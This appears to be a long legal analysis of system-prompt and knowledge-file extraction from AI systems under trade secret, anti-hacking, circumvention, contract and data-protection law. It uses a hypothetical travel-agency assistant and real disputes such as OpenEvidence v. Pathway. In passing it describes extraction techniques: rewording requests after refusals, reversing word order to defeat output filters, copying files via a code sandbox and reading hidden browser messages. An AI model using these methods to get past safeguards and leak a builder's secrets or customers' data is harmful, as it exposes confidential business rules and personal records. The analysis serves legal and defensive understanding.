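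If the agency put the prompt in a public repository, it is no longer secret, and copying it cannot be misappropriation. If an earlier extractor posted it there without permission, that person may still be liable for taking it while it was secret. Someone who finds it later has a good defence once the text has become generally known in the industry, though perhaps not if it has only been on an obscure page for a few hours. An unpublished newer version, or an unpublished prompt for another product, could still be a trade secret.

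The rival's case is strongest if it never asks for the prompt but rebuilds it from the assistant's ordinary answers, because the Act expressly permits reverse engineering and independent derivation. Gershenson and Pope give the example of a YouTuber who spent a year analysing Coca-Cola and produced a recipe described as chemically identical. A year's laboratory work also suggests that the recipe was not *readily* ascertainable, so one person's success would not necessarily end its trade secret protection against everyone else.

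The rival might still have to prove that it rebuilt the prompt itself. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the guide that contains Gershenson and Pope's chapter, describes a Chinese case in which a court gave two products identical test materials. The products gave closely matching results, including some of the same mistakes, and the court inferred that the defendant had used the claimant's algorithm and training data. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. With prompts, though, two products could share both because they use the same underlying model, so a rival that rebuilds a prompt would be wise to keep its drafts and test results.

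### Europe and China

The Lisbon agency would normally rely on Portuguese law, which implements the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. The directive's definition of a trade secret resembles the American one. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. It counts as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily access it.

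The directive allows people to acquire a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public, or of one lawfully in their possession if they have no valid duty to limit the acquisition. Read literally, the condition about duty applies only to products in someone's possession, so a customer of a public chatbot could argue that a ban in the terms of use makes no difference. The agency could point to the directive's introductory text, which permits reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It adds that national or EU law can limit such agreements.

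Contract terms may thus matter more in the EU than they did in *Aqua Connect*, at least for products that users possess. It is unclear whether a hosted chatbot is a "product" in this sense, since the user receives only its answers. The directive also prohibits unauthorised access to electronic files under the owner's control and any conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". The second prohibition, like the commercial morality standard in *duPont*, could cover a competitor who obtains a prompt by deceit without breaking into a system.

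China has gone furthest in recognising prompts as secrets. On 20 August 2026 its market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), published six model cases on trade secrets. China IP Law Update's *China’s SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* reports that in one of them SAMR held that an AI system's prompts, review rules and annotation specifications can be trade secrets separately from its source code. The decision comes from a regulator, not a court, but it rejects the idea that a prompt is too insubstantial to qualify. Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts* describes a case that a Chinese court considered in November 2025, but it concerned copyright in prompts for an image generator.

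Even if a prompt is a trade secret, some ways of obtaining it may be lawful. *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), the trade secret rules of China's market regulator SAMR, in force since 1 June, require businesses to act in good faith and follow commercial ethics when they acquire trade secrets. A Chinese developer whose rival extracted a prompt through the chat would have to persuade the regulator or a court that the rival had broken those standards.

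## Whether extraction is unauthorised access, circumvention or breach of contract

OpenEvidence's claims against Pathway for computer fraud, circumvention and breach of contract did not require a trade secret, so a builder can bring such claims even if its prompt is not one.

Computer fraud depends on whether a person had permission to enter a system, circumvention on whether they got past a technical lock on a copyrighted work, and breach of contract on whether they broke a promise. A customer who accepts terms that ban extraction, then asks the Lisbon assistant for its instructions and gets them, has broken a promise. But the customer had permission to use the assistant and probably did not get past a technical lock. OpenEvidence's suits against Pathway and Veracity ended before a judge ruled on any of these claims, so the closest guidance comes from rulings about other technology.

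### Gates up or down

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. Violators can go to prison, and some victims can sue.

For years, many courts read the Act so broadly that people exceeded their authorised access if they used a website in any way its owner had forbidden, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). This turned breaches of terms of service into hacking claims. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that researchers might violate the Act merely by testing a system in ways its terms prohibited.

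The Supreme Court rejected most of that approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does that by entering areas of a computer that are closed to them, such as restricted files or folders, and not by misusing areas that are open to them. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. It did not decide whether a contract or policy can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

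The data company hiQ collected LinkedIn profiles that members had made public and that anyone could view without logging in. LinkedIn objected, but in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, concluded that collecting data open to everyone was probably not access "without authorization".

### Whether a refusal is a gate

Customers may send the Lisbon assistant any message they like, so they are already authorised to use it. The dispute is about whether a separate access restriction protects the system prompt.

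OpenEvidence argued that prompt injection violates federal law, describing it as a way to trick a chatbot into divulging information it was designed to protect. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) also argues that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law, but focuses on users who get models to produce dangerous or illegal content.

Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* offers a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a surname, and the database carries them out. It cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who considers SQL injection unauthorised because it violates shared norms about how people may get information from a server. Extraction is technically similar, since both exploit a program that does not reliably separate instructions from data. But unlike a surname field, a chat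 box is meant to take instructions. A customer who asks the assistant for its system prompt uses the box in much the same way as one who tells it to answer in French.

A refusal is also less consistent than a gate such as a restricted folder, which checks who the user is and gives the same result each time. A model doesn't check this, and may refuse a message once and comply the next time. The builder can answer that an access control still counts if it sometimes fails, and that anyone who keeps trying after a refusal knows the text is off limits. Under *Van Buren*, that knowledge is probably not enough to make the access unauthorised, because the police sergeant in that case also knew he was breaking the rules.

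*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* similarly says that only "hacking to obtain access you don't have" can trigger the Act. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), however, calls the Act's application to adversarial attacks on AI a significant open question. Asking for a system prompt seems unlikely by itself to violate the Act, but a court could decide otherwise.

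When OpenAI's servers sent the text of uploaded knowledge files to users' browsers in hidden messages, users could read it without bypassing any access control. According to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) declined to hold a browser extension liable for passively collecting data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. A user who reads hidden messages in their own browser could argue that the same reasoning applies.

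Copying a file in the code sandbox to get round OpenAI's check on file downloads would be harder to defend than rewording a question. The user could point out that the platform allowed every step, but the check distinguishes between builders and users, so getting round it looks more like passing a closed gate.

### OpenEvidence's computer fraud count

OpenEvidence's best argument under the Act was that Pathway Medical's co-founder, Louis Mullie, had used someone else's identifier to get into the version reserved for healthcare providers. This argument did not depend on prompt injection. Pathway answered that, under *hiQ*, the Act does not apply to public websites, and that anyone could use OpenEvidence's chatbot without logging in. But that was true only of the limited public version, not the one Mullie allegedly used. *hiQ* is also a Ninth Circuit decision, so it did not bind the court,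 which was in Massachusetts.

Pathway could have argued instead that an identifier is not a password. The US government publishes the numbers in an online directory, so asking for one does little more than ask users whether they are healthcare providers. A court might consider this requirement a weak barrier to access, or not a barrier.

OpenEvidence also alleged that Pathway accessed its platform again after receiving a cease-and-desist letter dated 19 December 2024, while OpenEvidence was still blocking the accounts. This matters because the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform may revoke a company's access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, continued access after such a letter is unauthorised even if users have willingly shared their passwords with the company.

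A builder that discovers a rival's extraction attempts should therefore write to the rival telling it to stop. The letter may achieve little if the assistant is open to everyone, because LinkedIn sent hiQ such a letter and still failed to stop it under the Act. It should be more effective where users need an account.

Pathway also argued that it had obtained nothing and had caused no technical harm. The first argument is weaker here than in the trade secret claim, because the Act refers simply to "information", which might include an ordinary medical answer from the restricted version.

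To sue under the Act, a private company usually needs to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. OpenEvidence claimed to have spent well over that on investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway quoted a passage from *Van Buren* that limits damage and loss to "technological harms", such as corrupted files. But the Act's definition of loss expressly includes the cost of responding to an offence, which helps OpenEvidence if an offence occurred.

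The same definition counts lost revenue only if an interruption of service caused it, so revenue from the customers OpenEvidence said it had lost to Pathway would probably not count. OpenEvidence also cited a provision about damaging computers, but Pathway had a strong answer, since extraction copies text without changing the system.

### When a program does the asking

A rival can use a program to send the requests, as several research teams have done. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (4 August 2026), the Ninth Circuit considered who is responsible for a program's access.

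Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. All communication with Amazon comes from the user's browser. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would let Amazon recognise and block them. In March, a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop.

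The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. It reasoned that the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the user was the one accessing Amazon because the assistant is a tool, not a person. It also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

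By this reasoning, a company that distributes an extraction tool might avoid liability under the Act if the tool runs in its customers' browsers. A rival that sends requests from its own servers would itself be accessing the Lisbon assistant. The ruling does not settle whether the access would be authorised in either case.

McCarthy (2026) emphasises in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court also limited its decision to the facts before it. In a comment on that article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead. In a footnote, the court says that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, so users of an extraction tool could face a contract claim that the tool's maker avoids.

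### Whether a refusal is a technological measure

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute prohibits circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The usual example is the encryption on a film disc. A measure effectively controls access if it ordinarily requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumventing it means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

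The builder therefore has to show that copyright protects the hidden text. A long, original prompt probably qualifies, and so would the Lisbon agency's walking guide. The agency's five sentences of instructions might not, because copyright does not protect ideas or methods, and there are few ways to tell an assistant to keep its answers short. OpenEvidence said its protected works included source code, other software and the chatbot's answers. Its claim to the answers was doubtful because US copyright requires a human author.

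OpenEvidence's list of technological measures included identifiers, passwords, blocked accounts and the "defenses and rejections" in its code. The last item raises the question of whether a model's refusal can qualify as a technological measure.

In December 2025 a New York federal court ruled on a similar question in a case brought by Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and CNET. Its websites had robots.txt files, which tell automated visitors which pages to stay away from, and OpenAI's crawler allegedly ignored them. In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Stein (2025) compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign. They did not control access, because a crawler could read the pages without applying any information or process. Stein added that circumvention requires an act that disables or voids an access control, such as decrypting a work or hacking into a computer, and that ignoring an instruction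 does not qualify.

A defensive instruction resembles robots.txt, because both are written instructions to a program not to do something. A visitor's program can ignore robots.txt, but a defensive instruction is addressed to the model in the builder's application, and when the model follows it, the visitor does not get the protected text. In this respect, a refusal is closer to the robots.txt file in *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a case Stein distinguished because the file actually prevented users of an internet archive from viewing old web pages.

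A refusal still fits the statutory definition badly. A licensed player can unlock a film disc, but customers have no authorised way to unlock a system prompt in the chat. The builder could say that the authorised process is logging in to the page where it edits the prompt, but then the measure is the login, which extraction does not interfere with. Pathway cited an appeal court's statement in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) that section 1201 does not naturally cover a measure that blocks one form of access but "leaves another route wide open".

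It is also unclear what the user circumvents. Rewording a question doesn't disable anything, and the model may still refuse the next customer. The builder has a better case if it uses an output filter. A user who has the model reverse the word order to get text past the filter has bypassed it in the everyday sense, though perhaps not in the stricter sense that Stein applied.

Pathway also relied on a Massachusetts ruling, *Power v. Connectweb* (2024), that entering a valid username and password without permission is not circumvention. A rival who logs in with a stolen password could therefore violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act without violating section 1201.

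The most direct official statement comes from the US Copyright Office, which reviews exemptions to section 1201 every three years. In 2024 it considered a request to exempt research on AI safeguards. According to the passage Pathway quotes, it found that section 1201 "does not inhibit" such research to the extent that it uses adversarial prompting. Pathway took this to mean that adversarial prompts are not circumvention because they are technically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The finding supports that argument, but it concerned safeguards in general rather than the copying of a protected prompt, and courts do not have to follow it.

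### What terms of use add

A contract can prohibit conduct that the statutes on unauthorised access and circumvention do not cover. To enforce a term such as "users must not try to obtain the assistant's instructions", a builder has to prove that the user agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss.

Whether a user has agreed to a website's terms depends largely on how the site presents them. Courts readily enforce terms against people who ticked a box or pressed a button to accept. They are much more reluctant to enforce "browsewrap" agreements, which state, on a page that visitors may never open, that using the site means accepting the terms.

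OpenEvidence's terms were written to bind everyone who used the service, registered or not. Pathway argued that they were an unenforceable browsewrap under Massachusetts law because unregistered visitors never had to accept them. This is a good argument for a visitor to the public version, but Mullie had registered, and OpenEvidence alleged that he accepted the terms when he did so. Whether they bound him would probably have depended on how the registration page presented them.

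A contract claim also depends on the wording of the terms. OpenEvidence said its terms prohibited prompt injection, but the clauses it quoted were more general. One prohibited attempts to circumvent "any protective technological measure", which would again raise the question of whether a refusal is such a measure. Another prohibited searching its content with software tools other than ordinary web browsers, and Mullie may well have used a browser. The clauses against impersonation and false registration details were easier to apply, because they covered the use of the identifier regardless of what Mullie typed afterwards.

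Even a clear breach of contract may lead to only small damages. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and Pathway argued that an account with inaccurate details and a conversation "that went nowhere" had caused none. If a rival obtained the Lisbon agency's commission rates and used them to win over its hotels, the agency could try to recover the lost profit, but it would have to show that the rival's use of the rates caused the loss.

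The later history of *hiQ* shows that a contract claim can succeed where a computer fraud claim fails. According to Ropes & Gray, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The parties ended the case by agreeing to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. Because they agreed on the sum themselves, it is a poor guide to what a court would award for one leaked prompt. For many builders, an injunction would be more useful than damages.

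The Veracity suit provides no figure either. OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of breaking its terms of service to get into its product and obtain information, and the two companies settled. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health* reports that they did not publish the settlement terms. OpenEvidence also sued Veracity's co-founder, as it had sued Mullie. Suing an individual makes sense in a contract claim, because the person who accepted the terms of service may be the only one bound by them unless they were acting for the company.

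A contract binds only the parties to it. If a customer extracts the Lisbon prompt and sends it to a friend who never used the assistant, the friend has not breached it. If the assistant runs on someone else's platform, the agency may not be able to enforce the contract even against its own customers, because they may have accepted only the platform's terms.

OpenEvidence also sued Pathway for unfair competition under a Massachusetts law that allows up to triple damages. Pathway answered that this claim repeated the trade secret claim, and that the law covers only conduct that takes place primarily and substantially in Massachusetts, whereas Pathway and Mullie were in Canada. A builder also cannot count on a claim that the extractor has unfairly profited from its text. In the Ziff Davis case, Stein dismissed such a claim because federal copyright law already covered the unauthorised use of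 copyrighted works.

### Same prompt, different wrongs

The table gives the likely position in the United States. It assumes that the Lisbon assistant is open to the public but also has accounts, and that the agency's own terms for account holders ban extraction.

| What happens | Unauthorised access | Circumvention | Breach of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account holder asks for the prompt and gets it | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
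| A visitor who has never seen the terms does the same | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A rival uses a stolen password to reach an account and asks for the prompt | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely, if the rival never accepted the terms |
| A rival opens a new account after a letter banning it | Arguable | Unlikely | Likely |
| An account holder rewords a request to defeat an output filter | Unlikely | Arguable | Likely |

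The rival with the stolen password has probably behaved worst, but may be the only account user in the table who avoids a contract claim. The honest account holder who types one question is in almost the opposite position. A builder that wants to act against both needs both an access control and clear terms.

### A researcher who reports the leak

Suppose a security researcher opens an ordinary account, extracts the Lisbon assistant's prompt, reports the problem to the agency and does not publish the text. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exemption for research. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by Park and Albert, who see no violation if everything a researcher reaches is public or available with valid credentials issued to that researcher. This researcher fits that description well, and the Copyright Office's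 finding would help against a circumvention claim.

Contract law gives the researcher less protection. If the terms ban extraction, a researcher who extracts the prompt breaches them even with good intentions, although the agency would struggle to show that a private report caused it a loss. The platform could also close the researcher's account without going to court.

Even a small risk of prosecution or a lawsuit can discourage people from testing. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) cites a working paper in which 23 AI experts called for legal and technical protection for good-faith testing, partly because of uncertainty about how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to services such as ChatGPT.

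In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing that aims to find or fix a security flaw and is designed to avoid harm. It would probably protect this researcher from federal charges if an extractable prompt counts as a security flaw. Microsoft, for one, denies that it does. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

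Some companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their disclosure rules. OpenAI's bug bounty excludes most reports about the content of prompts and responses, so a researcher should check whether its safe harbour covers extraction before relying on it. The platform operator's promise also may not stop the agency from bringing its own claim.

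British law may be stricter than US law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to view some accounts did not extend to others of the same kind. A prosecutor could argue that permission to chat with an assistant does not extend to reading its prompt, and that the assistant's refusal to reveal the prompt would be evidence that the user knew this.

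The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right where the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Whether a refusal counts as a security measure therefore matters here too. In December 2025 Portugal added an exemption for security research to its cybercrime law. To qualify, researchers must promptly report what they find and must not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay. The exemption covers only criminal liability, so the Lisbon agency could still sue for breach of its terms.

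## What security regulators require of operators

A customer who gets personal data out of the Lisbon assistant may have broken no law, but the agency and its platform operator may have to answer to a regulator. The regulator will give less weight to how cleverly the customer worded the request than to whose data it was, who was responsible for it and how well they had protected it.

### Appropriate security and guaranteed security

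The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate security" for personal data in Article 5(1)(f). Under Article 32, an organisation must weigh the state of the art, the cost of a measure, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. US law usually calls a similar balance "reasonable" security. Neither standard requires a company to prevent every leak, so a company can suffer one without having broken the law.

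The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that a leak does not by itself prove that the security was inappropriate. The case concerned hackers who took the data of more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court also held that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate, so a builder needs records of its tests and decisions from before the leak. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, similarly said in 2014 that it did not require perfect security.

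These duties to maintain appropriate security exist to protect other people, whereas an owner that neglects the "reasonable measures" of trade secret law loses a right of its own.

The balance can be written as a rough formula. A precaution is worth taking if

*c* < *a* × (*l*<sub>0</sub> − *l*<sub>1</sub>) × *h*

Here *c* is the cost of the precaution, *a* is the chance that someone attempts extraction, *l*<sub>0</sub> and *l*<sub>1</sub> are the chances that the attempt succeeds without and with the precaution, and *h* is the harm. Suppose the agency uploads the booking records of 400 customers, a leak would cost each of them €20, and there is a 10% chance that someone tries. Removing the names first would take two hours of work, worth €60, and prevent the harm. If the agency believes its defensive instruction fails one time in a hundred, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × €8,000, or €8,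 and the work seems wasteful. But if the instruction fails nine times in ten, the expected harm is €720.

Regulators do not calculate security this way, and much of the harm they consider, such as distress, has no obvious price. The example still shows why published leak rates matter, because they change the answer even though the file, the cost and the customers stay the same.

### What a known weakness changes

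Studies have reported that roughly nine in ten live applications disclose their prompts, and OpenAI was warning builders about file downloads on its upload page by 14 November 2023. A builder can hardly argue now that a leak was unforeseeable.

Regulators have been severe with companies that ignored warnings. In June 2026 the FTC finalised an order against Illuminate Education, which stored school records, after a hacker obtained the personal data of 10.1 million students. The complaint alleged that Illuminate had promised to protect the data but had not taken reasonable security measures. According to Appel (2025), a reporter for Compliance Week, a vendor had allegedly told the company about major flaws in January 2020, and the company had not fixed them. The hacker later had unrestricted access for 13 days, according to Marashlian, a lawyer. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office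 (ICO) fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million in October 2025, partly because Capita had not fixed a weakness despite repeated warnings.

Illuminate and Capita could have fixed their flaws, but a builder cannot fully prevent extraction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and it advised them to design systems that limit the damage. This guidance helps a builder whose model reveals something harmless despite sensible precautions, but it counts against one who put customers' records where the model could read them, because keeping the records out would have been easy and would have worked.

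The state of the art also includes models that are better at keeping secrets. Several commercial models kept a planted code secret in October 2026, so a builder using one of them has a stronger argument that a defensive instruction was a reasonable precaution. The builder would still have to explain why it relied on the model when it could have removed the data, and what it did to test the instruction after the platform changed models.

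### Personal data in the European Union

The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. If the Lisbon agency uploaded customer records on a business plan, it would normally be the controller and the platform operator its processor. Article 32 binds both. The agency is responsible for what it uploads and the platform operator for its own servers, and a failure by one does not excuse a failure by the other.

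The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data or unauthorised access to it, so a breach can occur without anyone breaking in. If a customer types an ordinary question and receives a stranger's booking, the agency has probably had a breach, even though the customer has probably not committed computer fraud.

Under Article 33 the controller must then record every breach. It must also notify its data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34 it must tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the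 authority only for high-risk breaches.

The deadline starts when the controller becomes aware of a breach. Builders of custom GPTs cannot see users' conversations, so the agency might never learn about a leak unless the customer, the platform or a researcher reported it. Not knowing would delay the deadline, but it would not show that the security was appropriate. Article 32 also mentions regular testing, which is more important when a controller cannot monitor an application.

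### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Its list of threats includes "confidentiality attacks", which could cover extraction, although the article does not mention system prompts or uploaded files. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

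Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains Article 15. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

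The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to spell out what compliance involves. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to conform (Data Protection Report, 2026). If the standards include extraction tests, "appropriate" will have a much more definite meaning than it does under the GDPR.

The Lisbon assistant is not high-risk, since it only plans holidays, but an assistant that ranked job applicants would be high-risk. Under Article 25, someone who gives a general-purpose AI system a new, high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system. A recruiter who did this by filling in a form would take on the cybersecurity duty without having access to the model.

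The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It covers hosted software only as "remote data processing", which means that the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The Act would normally not cover an assistant that exists only on the agency's website. If the agency sold a phone app that relied on the agency's own server to plan trips, the Act would cover both the app and the server. It would also cover a programming assistant that people install on their computers.

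From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design such products to a level of security appropriate to the risks and, where their risk assessment makes it applicable, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Whether the second requirement covers prompt leaks depends on whether a leak counts as a vulnerability, on which Microsoft and Alibaba disagree. The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and include giving an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in the product. The case for reporting would be much clearer if someone obtained a password through the prompt and logged in with it than if they copied a rule about tone.

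### Unfairness, deception and health records in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the FTC relies on a statute that prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

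A platform with poor security can therefore act unfairly even if it promised nothing. Keeping data it promised to delete can be deceptive, even if its security is excellent, and the FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A first violation usually leads to an order, not a fine. Illuminate must run a security programme, delete data it does not need and report to the FTC for ten years, and the final version of the order added an explicit duty to minimise data, according to StateScoop. Breaking such an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. In 2018 a federal appeal court cancelled an order requiring the laboratory LabMD to make its security reasonable, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order about extraction would therefore need to name specific measures, such as checking access rights before a file search.

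The present commission is also cautious about AI. It reopened and cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* describes this as a retreat from theories based mainly on speculation that others might misuse a product. An article on Mondaq concludes that the FTC has largely stopped acting against companies over what their AI products can do. The Illuminate order shows that neither change protects an operator that loses people's records.

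Health records have stricter rules. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy statute, binds most healthcare providers and health insurers, and the "business associates" that handle electronic patient records for them. A platform that stores a clinic's patient file is usually a business associate and needs a contract saying so. The rule requires these organisations to analyse the risks accurately and thoroughly, and to reduce them to a level that is reasonable given the organisation's size, the costs, and the probability and gravity of the risks. A clinic that uploaded patient files to an assistant without considering extraction would struggle to show that its analysis was thorough.

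HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised. A clinic must tell patients about a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it.

### Britain and China

The UK kept the GDPR's security rules after leaving the EU, and the ICO enforces them. The NCSC's advice on language models is not binding, nor is the government's January 2025 AI cyber security code of practice, which includes a principle on documenting data, models and prompts. But a company that ignored such advice would find it harder to persuade the ICO in an investigation that its security reflected the state of the art.

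Article 11 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, bars providers from unlawfully keeping inputs and usage records that can identify a user or passing users' inputs to others. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures protect what users type but do not mention a builder's system prompt. China's general law on personal information adds duties to secure data and report leaks.

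| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who holds it | How regulators judge compliance | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Processing personal data | Controller and processor | Security appropriate to the risk, cost and state of the art | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover under Articles 32 to 34; up to €20 million or 4% under Article 5 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk AI system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider | Conformity assessment, helped by standards | Up to €15 million or 3% |
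| Cyber Resilience Act | Selling a connected product in the EU | Mainly the manufacturer | Risk assessment and listed security requirements | Up to €15 million or 2.5%; withdrawal from sale |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive commercial conduct | Most businesses | Injury weighed against benefits; misleading claims | An order, then penalties for breaking it |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Handling electronic patient records | Healthcare bodies and business associates | Risk analysis and reasonable measures | Fines of up to about $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision |
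| UK GDPR | Processing personal data | Controller and processor | As under the GDPR | Up to £17.5 million or 4% |
| Chinese rules | Offering generative AI to the public; handling personal information | Service provider and data handler | Lawful retention and sharing; necessary security measures | Correction orders and suspension; for serious data offences, up to ¥50 million or 5% |

Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage, the limit is normally the higher of the two, though the AI Act uses the lower one for small companies.

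### Regulators' chatbot cases so far

No regulator appears to have published a decision about the extraction of a system prompt or knowledge file. The nearest case concerns Iruda, a South Korean chatbot made by Scatter Lab. Iruda drew its replies from about 100 million sentences that real people had written in private messages, and users noticed personal details in some of the replies. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, mainly because it had collected the messages through other apps and used them for the chatbot without proper consent. The case supports the view that a builder can break the law by loading personal data into an application, before any user asks for it.

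Two regulators acted after a fault in ChatGT in March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The fault was in caching software and did not involve prompting the model to reveal data. One of the regulators, South Korea's commission, fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for reporting the incident late. It did not penalise the company's security measures, because it did not think OpenAI had neglected the usual precautions. Extraction is a much better-known problem than that fault was, so operators cannot count on the same leniency.

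Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach. The findings also covered OpenAI's use of personal data in training and its lack of age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision is better evidence of that regulator's thinking than of settled law.

The FTC has asked chatbot companies how they use or share personal information from conversations. The inquiry is a study and does not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

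### A leaked prompt with only business rules

If a rival extracts only the Lisbon assistant's five sentences, the GDPR and its notification deadlines do not apply, because the sentences contain no personal data. Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply either, because the assistant is not high-risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover an assistant on a website. The agency may have suffered a loss, but these rules mostly protect other people from the agency's mistakes.

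The result changes if someone promised secrecy. A platform that offers builders a setting for confidential prompts makes a claim about its product, and the FTC can treat small businesses as consumers. A deception case would depend on the wording of that claim. It may be true that the prompt will not appear on the application's public page, but a label saying that users cannot read the prompt is hard to defend because studies have shown that they usually can.

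The rules may also interest a consumer protection regulator. EU consumer law prohibits showing search results without clearly disclosing payment for a higher ranking, and the prompt tells the assistant to recommend partner hotels first. If the hotels' commissions buy that position and customers aren't told, the leaked prompt would be evidence against the agency. The offence would be the undisclosed paid ranking, which predates the leak.

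### A leaked file of customers' records

Now suppose the agency uploads 400 past bookings with names, email addresses, passport numbers and travel dates, so that the assistant can suggest similar trips. A customer asks for examples and receives six complete bookings. This is a personal data breach, and the agency would struggle to prove that its security was appropriate, because the assistant did not need passport numbers to suggest trips and the agency could easily have deleted them. The GDPR separately requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need, so the upload was probably unlawful even before the breach.

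The platform's responsibility depends on how the records got out. If the model quoted them in an answer, the platform could say that it did what the builder configured it to do. If the platform's servers sent the whole file to the browser in a hidden message, or let the customer copy it in the code sandbox despite a rule against downloads, the platform's own system failed. Shen and colleagues found both faults on OpenAI's platform.

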